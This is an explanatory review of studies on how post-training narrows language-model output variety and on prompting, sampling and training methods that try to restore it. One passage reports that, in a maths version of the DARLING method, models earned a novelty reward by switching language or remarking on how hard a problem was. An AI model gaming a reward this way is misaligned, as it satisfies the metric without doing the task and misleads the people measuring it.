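To find out what supervised fine-tuning adds, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary requests with answers and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used an image that the model was likely to choose for those topics.

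The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the topics, one image was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. Averaged across topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of the metaphors. Since none of these images appeared in the 30 training metaphors, the model can only have learned a format from them, and its tendency to repeat these images must have come from earlier training.

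In the next experiment, they added one metaphor about each of the five topics and used the same request in training as in the test. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image rose to between 48 and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1 to 12%. They also tried food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model never used the sandwich image and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

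They conclude from this that the examples can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, still only about 0.5 to 0.7% of the examples. Fine-tuning can apparently establish an answer that the base model would almost never give, but this takes more repetition than strengthening an answer the model already tends to give. Fortier and colleagues reply that models converge on many answers that never occur in the post-training data, so even one copy is a generous test. That seems right for rivers and shadows, but less so for names or phrases that recur throughout a developer's dataset.

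Adding the food metaphors also made the model's usual metaphors less common, which the conclusion does not mention. In a version of the experiment that updated all the model's parameters, the share of nostalgia metaphors that used a photograph fell from 79% to 32%, and the share of time metaphors that used a river fell from 57% to 39%. None of the answers mentioned food, so a few odd examples may have weakened the model's preference for its usual metaphors without leading it to use food instead. In the main version, the average share fell less, from 39% to 32%, and ordinary differences between training runs could explain some of that fall.

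All these fine-tuning results come from one base model and about a thousand examples, while commercial datasets contain millions. Fortier and colleagues also changed only individual examples and say that the effect of shifting the whole dataset is untested.

### Different training data for the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues come closer to testing whole datasets. They compared three lines of seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models built from the same base model. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

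Each model answered every request 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. The table shows the change in the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
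| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The stage that looks most harmful depends on the model line. Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third, which gives the judge-based explanation some support. In the Think line, it removed only about a tenth of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to its two similar sources of training examples, and recommend that developers draw examples from more models.

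Their comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources, however. The Instruct line's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, so the 38-point loss is the net result of two rounds. The second round brought back a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed. In one respect this makes the result more interesting, because it means that further fine-tuning on different data made the answers more varied. But the new examples also left out the written reasoning and added other kinds of task, so the content changed together with the sources. (The loss wasn't simply a product of the reasoning format, since switching the reasoning off did not bring variety back.)

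The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't rule out the judges as a cause either. Those models earned rewards mainly for correct mathematics, working code and following instructions, not for a particular kind of story. The result shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow answers much, but it doesn't show what would have happened if judges had chosen between stories. Variety fell further where the reward was strictest. The versions trained on code kept 88% of the base model's variety, compared with 99% for the one trained to follow instructions.

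The trade-off between variety and quality is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, calculated from embeddings, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models were equivalent to about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In the Think line, the wording became less repetitive even as the stories became more alike. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's variety in stories but won only about half its comparisons.

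The 97% result is weak evidence that better stories have to be more alike, because almost any trained assistant would beat a base model at following a writing prompt. To test whether the narrowing was necessary, judges would have to compare stories from two trained assistants, one with more varied output than the other.

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety again using only correct answers, to separate lost mistakes from lost alternatives. In one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety had been mistakes. The share that remained was 57 to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with strict formatting rules. The same separation isn't possible for metaphors or stories, because they have no wrong answers.

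Parikh's comparison of two much larger models, DeepSeek v3-0324 and DeepSeek v3.2, also suggests that training after the base model matters. By his reading of the company's documents, both descend from the same V3 base. On his surprisal measure, v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of the 105 models. The older model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the newer one did so in 7. When asked for a language, v3.2 sometimes answered Esperanto or Swahili.

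Much of that gap is a difference in how widely each model's answers vary. When both models always took their most probable token, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so about a third of the gap remained. Their favourite answers still differ in 40 of the 96 categories. v3.2 also went through continued training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Still, it shows that two models descended from the same base model can end up far apart in the census, with one among the most unusual and the other near the middle.

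### Whether fine-tuning reveals the favourites or creates them

Fortier and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning reveals a convergence that was already there, while Karouzos and colleagues say that the training data determine the convergence. These claims conflict less than they seem to.

Suppose a base model treats "Name a tree" as a question to an assistant 20% of the time, and outputs "oak" in 75% of those cases and 10% of the others. Overall, it outputs "oak" 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 23% of the time. Fine-tuning that only makes the model always treat the prompt as a question to an assistant would raise this to 75%, even if no training example mentioned a tree. Fine-tuning on examples in which 75% of the trees are oaks would also raise it to 75% if the model matched that proportion exactly, so a researcher couldn't tell from the answers alone which kind of fine-tuning caused the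 increase.

The experiments suggest that convergence comes both from fixing the context and from the training examples themselves. The 30 metaphors produced favourites even for topics they never mentioned, which is evidence for the effect of context. The word "serendipity" is evidence for the effect of the examples. OLMo's largest base model never produced it, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. In examples that teach the use of software tools, an invented random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. He treats this as a correlation because he did not retrain the model without those examples.

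The later stages reduced the word's share to 7% and then to 2%. The judges behind OLMo's preference data evidently did not make the model favour this word more. The two smaller models he tested did not produce it at any stage. It is still unclear how assistants from so many other developers came to favour it.

Researchers disagree about what more varied fine-tuning data would achieve. Fortier and colleagues doubt it would solve the problem, because the base model's preferences would still affect the output. Karouzos and colleagues expect broader data to slow the loss of diversity but not necessarily to leave more of it at the end, since Think and Instruct finished within four points of each other. But the two lines descend from the same model and share much of their later training, so their similar endpoints are weak evidence of a general floor.

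*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports more encouraging results for supervised fine-tuning. It measures the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which is Σ pᵢ² if answer i has probability pᵢ. Four small assistants answered opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. For three of them, a match was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as it was for real members of the group. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on people's actual answers. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of model to human match probability was within 10% of 1 for every model on all three surveys.

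Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, though it can when there are too few examples. One model that started close to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.2 before it recovered. But the surveys offered fixed options, and the researchers had many people's answers to the same questions. Ordinary fine-tuning data often contain only one answer per request, so they don't show which other answers would have been equally good. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found a similar problem in board games. Standard supervised fine-tuning made models concentrate on fewer moves than their accuracy required, and training them on several equally good moves for each position partly reduced this narrowing.

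In the missing experiment, researchers would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same requests, changing only whether the example answers come from one assistant, many assistants or many people. They would then put two copies of each version through the same preference optimisation, one with ordinary pairs and one with pairs in which both answers are equally typical. After each step, they would measure variety with the census questions and some longer requests, and they would repeat the training several times. Parikh proposes a small part of this, training an open base model with and without the examples that contain "serendipity".

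If "oak" and the river stayed dominant even after training on many people's answers, the base model's preferences would be the main cause. If they became less common, that would point instead to the examples developers now use. If they became less common but returned after preference optimisation with ordinary pairs, and not with the matched ones, that would be the best evidence so far for typicality bias. Repeating the comparison on a base model trained without chatbot-written text would show how much of the base model's preference came from human writing.

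## Whether prompting and sampling restore variety

Users can reword a request, and developers can change how the software samples tokens, without retraining the model or giving it more information about what the user needs, such as success criteria. If these changes make answers much more varied, the model must still be able to produce the less common answers, even if training has made them unlikely.

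### Higher temperatures and min-p

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, even though the choice between a river and a thief may depend on only one. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a senseless token from 0.1% to 2% at each step, the share of 50-token replies without one falls from 95% to 36%.

In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as high as 5 while sampling each token from only the 10 or 20 most probable. They collected 128 replies per request and used similarity scores to estimate how many were effectively different, counting only replies with at least 95% of the model's usual quality. For image requests, the model wrote a detailed caption, another model drew it, and the researchers compared the pictures.

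| Sampling | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Temperature 3, top 10 tokens | 3.28 | 3.07 | 4.66 |
| Temperature 3, top 20 tokens | 3.46 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Temperature 5, top 20 tokens | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |

Changing the sampling temperature made chat replies and images slightly more varied, but hardly any stories were still good enough to count. Many users of commercial models can't change this setting. According to Geng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't accept a different temperature when they reason before answering.

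Min-p is meant to make high temperatures usable. To do this, it excludes nearly all other tokens when one is much more likely than the rest, but can keep dozens when no token stands out. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which proposed the method, reported that people rated Llama 3 70B's creative writing as better and more varied with min-p than with top-p.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling at a high temperature on their open-ended requests. Extreme repetition fell slightly, but most pairs of replies were still very similar. The researchers concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", so that variety would not depend on users.

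Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, and that Jiang and colleagues did not test any change in training either. They also argue that nobody has shown that min-p adds variety. They base this last objection on an earlier paper by Schaeffer and two colleagues, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), which reanalysed the ratings that min-p's developers released.

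The original analysis had left out a third of the scores. Schaeffer and his colleagues used the full data from the high-variety settings to compare min-p with top-p and with plain sampling at three temperatures, for both quality and variety. In almost every case, they could not distinguish min-p from the alternatives. The low-variety settings were a poor test because they set top-p at 0.1, which leaves only the most probable token whenever its probability is 10% or more. Min-p's developers later ran a second study with a top-p of 0.9, and Schaeffer and his colleagues found no advantage for min-p there either.

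The reply shows that min-p's failure doesn't establish a need for new training, but the failure is still informative. The reanalysis compared min-p with other samplers at the same temperature, whereas Jiang and colleagues used min-p and also raised the temperature, and most of the repetition remained. Together with the results for GPT-OSS, this suggests that changing sampling settings does little to reduce repetition.

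### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues had not tested different wordings, so Schaeffer and colleagues did. They compared "Write a metaphor about time", and the same request for eleven other topics, with five rewordings chosen in advance:

- ask for a "creative" metaphor
- ask for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity
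- tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- tell the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

Each of 15 models answered every version 50 times per topic. The researchers measured the variety of the embeddings in three ways. One of them, effective rank, converts the share of the variation along each direction into an effective number of directions, using the same formula as the effective number of answers. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 across the pooled replies of all the models.

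All five rewordings made each model's replies more varied in most comparisons. The differences between the models' average replies increased less, and on one of the three measures they did not increase. Longer replies can't explain the gains in variety, because the poet prompt had the largest effect and produced the shortest replies.

Embeddings also respond to wording, so a language model sorted samples of the replies by main idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34 or 35% of the replies that the model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

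The share of unclassifiable replies rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes this result hard to interpret. Those replies may contain rare ideas, in which case the count misses much of the new variety, or they may just be obscure, in which case the rewordings made the metaphors worse. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

Parikh's census of one-word answers gives a plainer example of asking for something less obvious. In an earlier version, with 44 models, he changed "Name a fruit" to "Name an unusual fruit". The number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Even if the nine rarest fruits had been equally common, the effective number of fruits would have been only about 4.7.

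Asking for an "unusual fruit" helps someone who is tired of apples, but a thousand people who ask for one will mostly get durians and rambutans, because a few answers dominate that category too. The same could happen with the poet prompt if everyone used it, although its replies were more varied than the fruits.

Instructions to avoid generic web design may have the same problem. If a prompt bans one overused font or colour, the model may use the next most common one instead. Most of the student websites made with Lovable shared a few layouts, even though the assignment rewarded originality. But Boussioux and colleagues did not compare sites made with and without instructions to avoid generic design, so such instructions may still help.

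### Asking for several answers at once

A model that answers each request in a new conversation doesn't know what it said the last time. If it writes five jokes in one reply, the earlier jokes are part of the text it is continuing, and it can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues build on this with a method they call verbalized sampling:

1. The prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee."
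2. The model writes five jokes and puts a number beside each one. In their example the numbers run from 0.18 down to 0.07 and add up to 0.62.
3. If the user needs only one joke, a program draws it at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the numbers. In proportion, the first joke in the example has a chance of 0.18/0.62, or 29%, and the least likely one has 11%.

When a model is asked to list answers with probabilities, it writes those probabilities as text. They are not the token probabilities that the software uses. Zhang and colleagues base this request on their typicality account. If training has pushed the model towards the most typical answer to any request, then the most typical answer to a request for a distribution should be a spread of answers similar to the one in the pretraining text. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, its averages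 over ten attempts were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. It kept giving a few states, such as California and Texas, when it named one at a time.

The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per request. The first three rows of the table show the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100. The other three show people's ratings of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

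| | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, already produced 59 to 89% of that increase. The probabilities seem to matter more in human ratings of poems and stories, where the plain list brought little improvement.

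The method lowered quality by about 4 points for two smaller models and about 3 points for two larger ones, on a scale where poems scored around 60 to 66. Asking the model to think step by step before answering removed most of that loss. The model also has to write five answers when the user may want only one, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls if the list gets too long.

Geng and colleagues later found that asking for a plain list, without probabilities, often produced more variety than verbalized sampling and the other existing methods they tried. They suggest this may be because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 replies per request. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one prompt produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. The evidence is therefore stronger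 for asking for several answers at once than for asking for their probabilities.

A list helps a person who reads all of it. If ten people each ask for five coffee jokes, they may all get much the same five, and anyone who uses only the first joke may still get the usual one. Picking a joke at random from the list avoids the second problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations about giving to charity and found that when a program had to pick one of several candidate replies at each turn, the amounts donated became more like those in real conversations.

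Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 70B for poems after each stage of its post-training. With an ordinary request, the distance score fell from 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout, about two thirds of the base model's 45.4. DPO therefore made varied poems less likely in reply to an ordinary request, but the model could still write them. The remaining gap from the base model may be a real loss of variety, or it may reflect incoherent text in the base model's output.

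Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the model separately for each question. They had 18 open models write 50 answers per question, added up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divided by the highest total possible. On questions from WildChat, the best single model scored 23.8%. Always picking the best model for each question would have scored 33.0%, and a program trained to predict the best model scored 26.3%. The program scored higher than the best single model because the models it picked gave better answers, although fewer distinct ones (38.1 against 42.6).

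### Longer lists and the answers below the default

Five answers may be too few to show what else a model can offer. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) borrow free listing from anthropology, a technique in which people name everything they can think of in a domain, such as local plants. Items that many people name early count as more salient.

Their method, CHOIR, asks a model for its top 25 answers to a question, ranked from most to least confident. It repeats the request five times at each of up to three temperatures and with two wordings, one of which tells the model to push beyond its first instincts. A second model extracts the items, and a clustering program groups those that express the same concept. The salience of a concept is

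S = (1/N) Σ (L − R + 1) / L,

where N is the number of lists, L the length of a list and R the concept's rank in it, and the sum covers only the lists that contain the concept. A concept that comes first in one list of 25, thirteenth in another and nowhere in a third scores (1 + 0.52 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.51.

Wigler and Tsfasman applied this to nine models and the 100 hand-checked requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. The models' rankings overlapped more than chance would predict for 93 of the 100 requests. The overlap averaged about 6.5 times the chance level for roughly the narrowest quarter of requests, such as those to paraphrase a given text, but only 1.09 times for the 13 broadest.

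Metaphors about time were among the broadest requests. When models write just one, a river appears 80 to 90% of the time, so the lists give a very different impression of what the models can produce. The overlap measure gives most weight to the top of each list, so two models that both put the river first and shared nothing else would score about 0.25. The average for the broadest requests was 0.03. Some of this difference may come from the clustering, which could put two versions of the same idea into separate groups.

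The instruction to push beyond first instincts also seemed to help. For 65 of the 100 requests, more than half of the concepts the model gave under this instruction had not appeared with the plain wording. But two batches of lists with the same wording would also differ somewhat, so part of that novelty may be chance. Wigler and Tsfasman don't claim that the additional concepts are useful. They see the method as a way to find uncommon answers that a model gives repeatedly, which people can then assess.

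One of their results resembles the durian problem. They gave the models five invented personalities and compared lists from different models with the same personality. For 82 of the 100 requests, the models agreed with one another more than they had without a personality. On the broadest requests, the average overlap rose from 0.03 to 0.11. A personality may move each model away from its usual answer, but models given the same one tend to move in a similar direction.

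### Letting dice choose

In verbalized sampling, a program can make the random choice. Geng and colleagues extend this to every important decision in a text. Before writing, the model lists the decisions that will shape its reply. For a story about a dog, the first might be the setting. The model lists several settings, such as a modern suburb and historical Japan, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. After the last decision, it drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

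Each choice changes the later options, so the number of possible stories grows quickly. A dog story set in ancient Rome can involve gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, which a list of general dog stories might never include.

With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 replies per chat request, the method produced an effective number of different replies 7.1 times as high as ordinary sampling did. About 55 replies from the method were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. The method still worked when the software always took the most probable token, which fits the idea that the variety comes from the dice.

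The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With 128 chat replies, the full version scored 10.6. When Opus 4.8 made the "random" choices itself, the score fell to 5.3, because it tended to choose options from the middle of its own list. The model can evidently name many options but is poor at choosing evenly among them. Listing complete plans and drawing one scored 7.6.

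This is the largest increase in variety that any of these studies reports without retraining. It comes from the method's own developers, who published it in October 2026 and measured quality mostly with language models as judges. Each reply also takes many steps, and rolling dice doesn't take into account what the user needs. For the coffee company's table, the dice might select the finance director's question about the price or the warehouse manager's question about beans, and only the person asking can say which report would be useful.

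### Answers with and without reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some let users turn this off. Two studies seem to conflict on whether turning it off restores variety.

Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of the OLMo 3 Think models by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Across 15 tasks, this generally did not make the final answers more varied. The average embedding distance did rise by 0.046 for stories and by 0.025 for instructions with strict formatting rules, recovering about 14% and 16% of the distance that post-training had removed. Accuracy fell by 18% on school maths and 32% on one set of programming problems.

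Parikh compared one-word answers from 25 hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning. Answers from 22 of the models were less conventional without reasoning. Average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so a typical answer given without reasoning was about two thirds as common among other models as one given with it.

The two studies measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's replies differ from each other, while surprisal depends on how common an answer is among other models. If a model always said "maple" without reasoning and always said "oak" with it, and oak was the rarer answer, reasoning would make its answers less conventional but no more varied. This difference in measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models with high surprisal in the census also tended to vary their answers more.

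The tasks may matter too. For a one-word answer, reasoning lets a model generate several candidates and choose the safest. Suppose a model answers "oak" 60% of the time without reasoning. If it first generates three trees, each with an independent 60% chance of being an oak, and picks oak whenever it is among them, it will answer "oak" 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. A maths problem usually has one correct result whether or not the model reasons first. The small increase for stories suggests that reasoning may narrow some open-ended answers in the OLMo models as well.

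The models also had different training. OLMo 3 Think learned to reason before every answer, so its training did not prepare it for an empty reasoning section. Developers of hybrid models expect people to use both modes and may train each on different examples. Providers may also use different sampling settings in the two modes, in which case the reasoning itself would explain only part of Parikh's result. Running the census on the OLMo models with and without reasoning, and counting how many different answers each hybrid model gives in each mode, would help separate these explanations.

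The experiment by Karouzos and colleagues supports the claim that removing the reasoning doesn't restore variety in these models. This is narrower than their conclusion that changes made after training can't solve the loss of variety by themselves. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the language of the reasoning can help. Qwen3-8B gave more varied answers when it reasoned in Bulgarian or Hebrew than when it reasoned in English or Chinese. Choosing a language at random from about 100 for each answer increased variety further, and its advantage over any single language grew as the number of answers rose to 200.

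## Whether different training restores variety

Prompts and sampling settings help only the people who use them. If developers changed the training, even a plain request could get varied answers. Jiang and colleagues called for such changes, and other researchers have tested several, mostly in the later stages of training.

### Choosing rare but good answers as examples

Suppose a model gives four answers to a request for a coffee joke. Two are the mugging joke, which a reward model scores 0.9 each time. The others are a pun that scores 0.7 and a feeble joke that scores 0.3. Preference optimisation often pairs the best answer with the worst, so the model would learn to prefer the mugging joke to the feeble one, and training would not reinforce the pun.

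*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the preference pairs for DPO are chosen. Its method, DivPO, pairs the rarest good answer, as the preferred one, with the most common poor answer, as the rejected one. If "good" means scoring in the top 40% of the score range, the cut-off in this example is 0.66, so the pun counts as good. It is also rarer than the mugging joke, so the model learns to prefer the pun to the feeble joke.

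"Diverse Preference Optimization" tested its method, DivPO, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open assistant. In one test, the model had to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model called more than 10% of them Astrid. Averaged across the three details, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid answers for the original model, 8.5% after ordinary DPO and 54% after DivPO. A reward model gave the answers from all three versions about the same quality score. The original model's 24% is somewhat inflated, because fewer than half of its answers had the required format, and a smaller set of answers contains fewer repeats.

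In another test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than those from ordinary DPO, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The 74.6% measures variety in the word lists, although the paper's abstract calls it an increase in story diversity. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's lists contained only 15% more distinct words and scored about 2% lower. With the setting that most favored variety, the stories contained 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower. These word counts don't show whether the plots also varied.

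### Raising the reward for answers that differ

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, include variety in the reward. Their method, DARLING, builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each request, GRPO samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

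DARLING first multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that it differs from. A small classifier, trained on human judgments, decides whether two answers amount to the same thing. For the four coffee jokes, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Quality | Differs from | DARLING reward | Push from quality alone | Push with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging joke (each copy) | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
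| Pun | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Feeble joke | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.25 |

Rewarding quality alone makes only the mugging joke more likely. DARLING reinforces the pun most and still makes the feeble joke less likely, even though nothing else in the group resembles it.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from WildChat. The table shows the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, and the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, a test of quality with GPT-4o as the judge.

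| Training | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: wins | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model, but it increased variety in the larger one by 44% over the starting point. Both models also did better on quality than the ones trained for quality alone, including on a creative writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The OLMo stories lacked a comparison like this, because the only varied alternative was a base model that wrote badly. These results suggest that much of the narrowing from reward training is unnecessary.

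The judges were all language models, though, and one example from the paper shows a drawback they might miss. A user asks which shop to check first for a leather wallet, and says they want one suggestion and don't need an explanation. The original 70B model names Amazon all four times. The DARLING model names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but adds a paragraph of reasons each time.

How much variety training restores depends heavily on how the reward defines "different". The smaller model gave 5.49 distinct answers when Li and colleagues rewarded different meanings, but only 3.59 when they rewarded unusual word sequences. In a version for maths problems, models often earned the word-sequence reward by switching language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

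Another technical choice mattered slightly more. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which can turn tiny, meaningless differences between answers into large ones. DARLING leaves this step out, and adding it lowered the count to 3.35.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with combining GRPO and rewards for variety. Suppose the group contains only two jokes, each with a quality of 0.9. Both earn 0.9 if they are different and zero if they are the same. In either case, the difference between each reward and the group's average is zero, so the model learns nothing about variety.

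The problem arises because a repeated joke also lowers the reward of the other copy. Training for the group's total reward would count that harm in full. In a group of K answers, GRPO instead gives an answer's effect on the others a weight of −1/(K − 1), so an answer gains slightly by making the others look worse. Bonuses for differing from other answers, when added to the quality score, keep only

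(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of their proper weight, which is nothing for groups of two and 3/7 for groups of eight. Larger groups lose less overall. In Gao and colleagues' calculations with quality-weighted rewards, a well-tuned GRPO reached 11% of the best possible result with two answers and 96% with eight. Li and colleagues used eight, which may be why DARLING worked.

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with K times the change it makes to the group's average reward. For the four coffee jokes, the pushes become −0.33 for each copy of the mugging joke, +0.60 for the pun and +0.07 for the feeble joke. The repeated joke becomes less likely. But the group has so little variety that even the feeble joke gets some credit for being different, so a reward like this could lower quality somewhat.

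In tests on Qwen3.5-9B with two answers per question, GRPO made the model's answers to opinion surveys less like people's, raising the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO, the corrected version, lowered it to 0.08. Team-GRPO also scored higher than GRPO on NoveltyBench's combined measure of quality and variety, by 1.16 points with two answers per question and 0.56 with eight. It still scored higher when a different language model judged the answers.

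### Changing the penalty

The drift penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model close to its starting point, and it discourages the model from putting all its probability on one answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes giving each job its own weight. If β is the weight on staying close to the starting model and v the weight on entropy, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/v) · exp(r(y) / v).

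When v equals β, this is the usual formula. Suppose the starting model gives the first of two answers 90% of the time, and judges prefer that answer in 73% of comparisons. If v and β are both 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer almost every time. Raising v to 1 while keeping β at 0.1 lowers its share to 77%, close to the judges' 73%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the judges disagree. If 27% of them have different taste, a model that usually tells the first joke and sometimes the second serves them better. If those judges are mistaken, the model gives a worse answer about a quarter of the time. In the paper's dataset, raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and the method worked best at a setting between the usual one and full proportionality.

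Another option is to reverse the penalty. The usual penalty averages ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's own answers, so it stays small even if the model stops giving one of them. If two answers start at 50% each, the penalty for dropping one is at most 0.69β. The reversed penalty averages ln(π₀/π) over the starting model's answers, and it grows without limit as either answer disappears. In reasoning tasks, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual penalty led to a single style of solution and the reversed one to several. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reversed penalty gave the most variety but lower accuracy.

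Some researchers change the objective more radically. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that answers end up with probabilities in proportion to their rewards. If two jokes had a reward of 1 and a third had 0.5, the model would learn to tell them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. But a long reply has countless mediocre versions, and together they could leave little probability for the good ones. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) avoids this in principle by maximising entropy only among models that meet a quality requirement.

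### Training on several valid answers

Training can also show a model directly that a request has many good answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models to spread their probability over the valid answers in the right proportions. In 21 comparisons with base models, this brought the probabilities closer to those proportions in ten, left them about as close in ten and moved them further away in one. Ordinary instruction tuning moved them much further away. Each task had a limited set of valid answers, so the fit could be calculated without a judge, but the results may not carry over to stories or reports. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing fine-tuning examples from several assistants, which has a similar aim.

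*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead trains a model to put several plausible answers in one reply, which builds the list-writing approach from the previous section into training. On medical and general questions, the model covered more of the correct answers and used fewer tokens in total. Models trained to give a single answer were still right more often with their first choice.

Most of these methods start from an assistant whose earlier training has already determined which answers it favours. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead starts from a base model, giving it more pretraining on varied creative writing before rewarding it for variety. This order makes sense if Fortier and colleagues are right that the base model's preferences limit what later training can do.

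### Fewer bad answers as well as less variety

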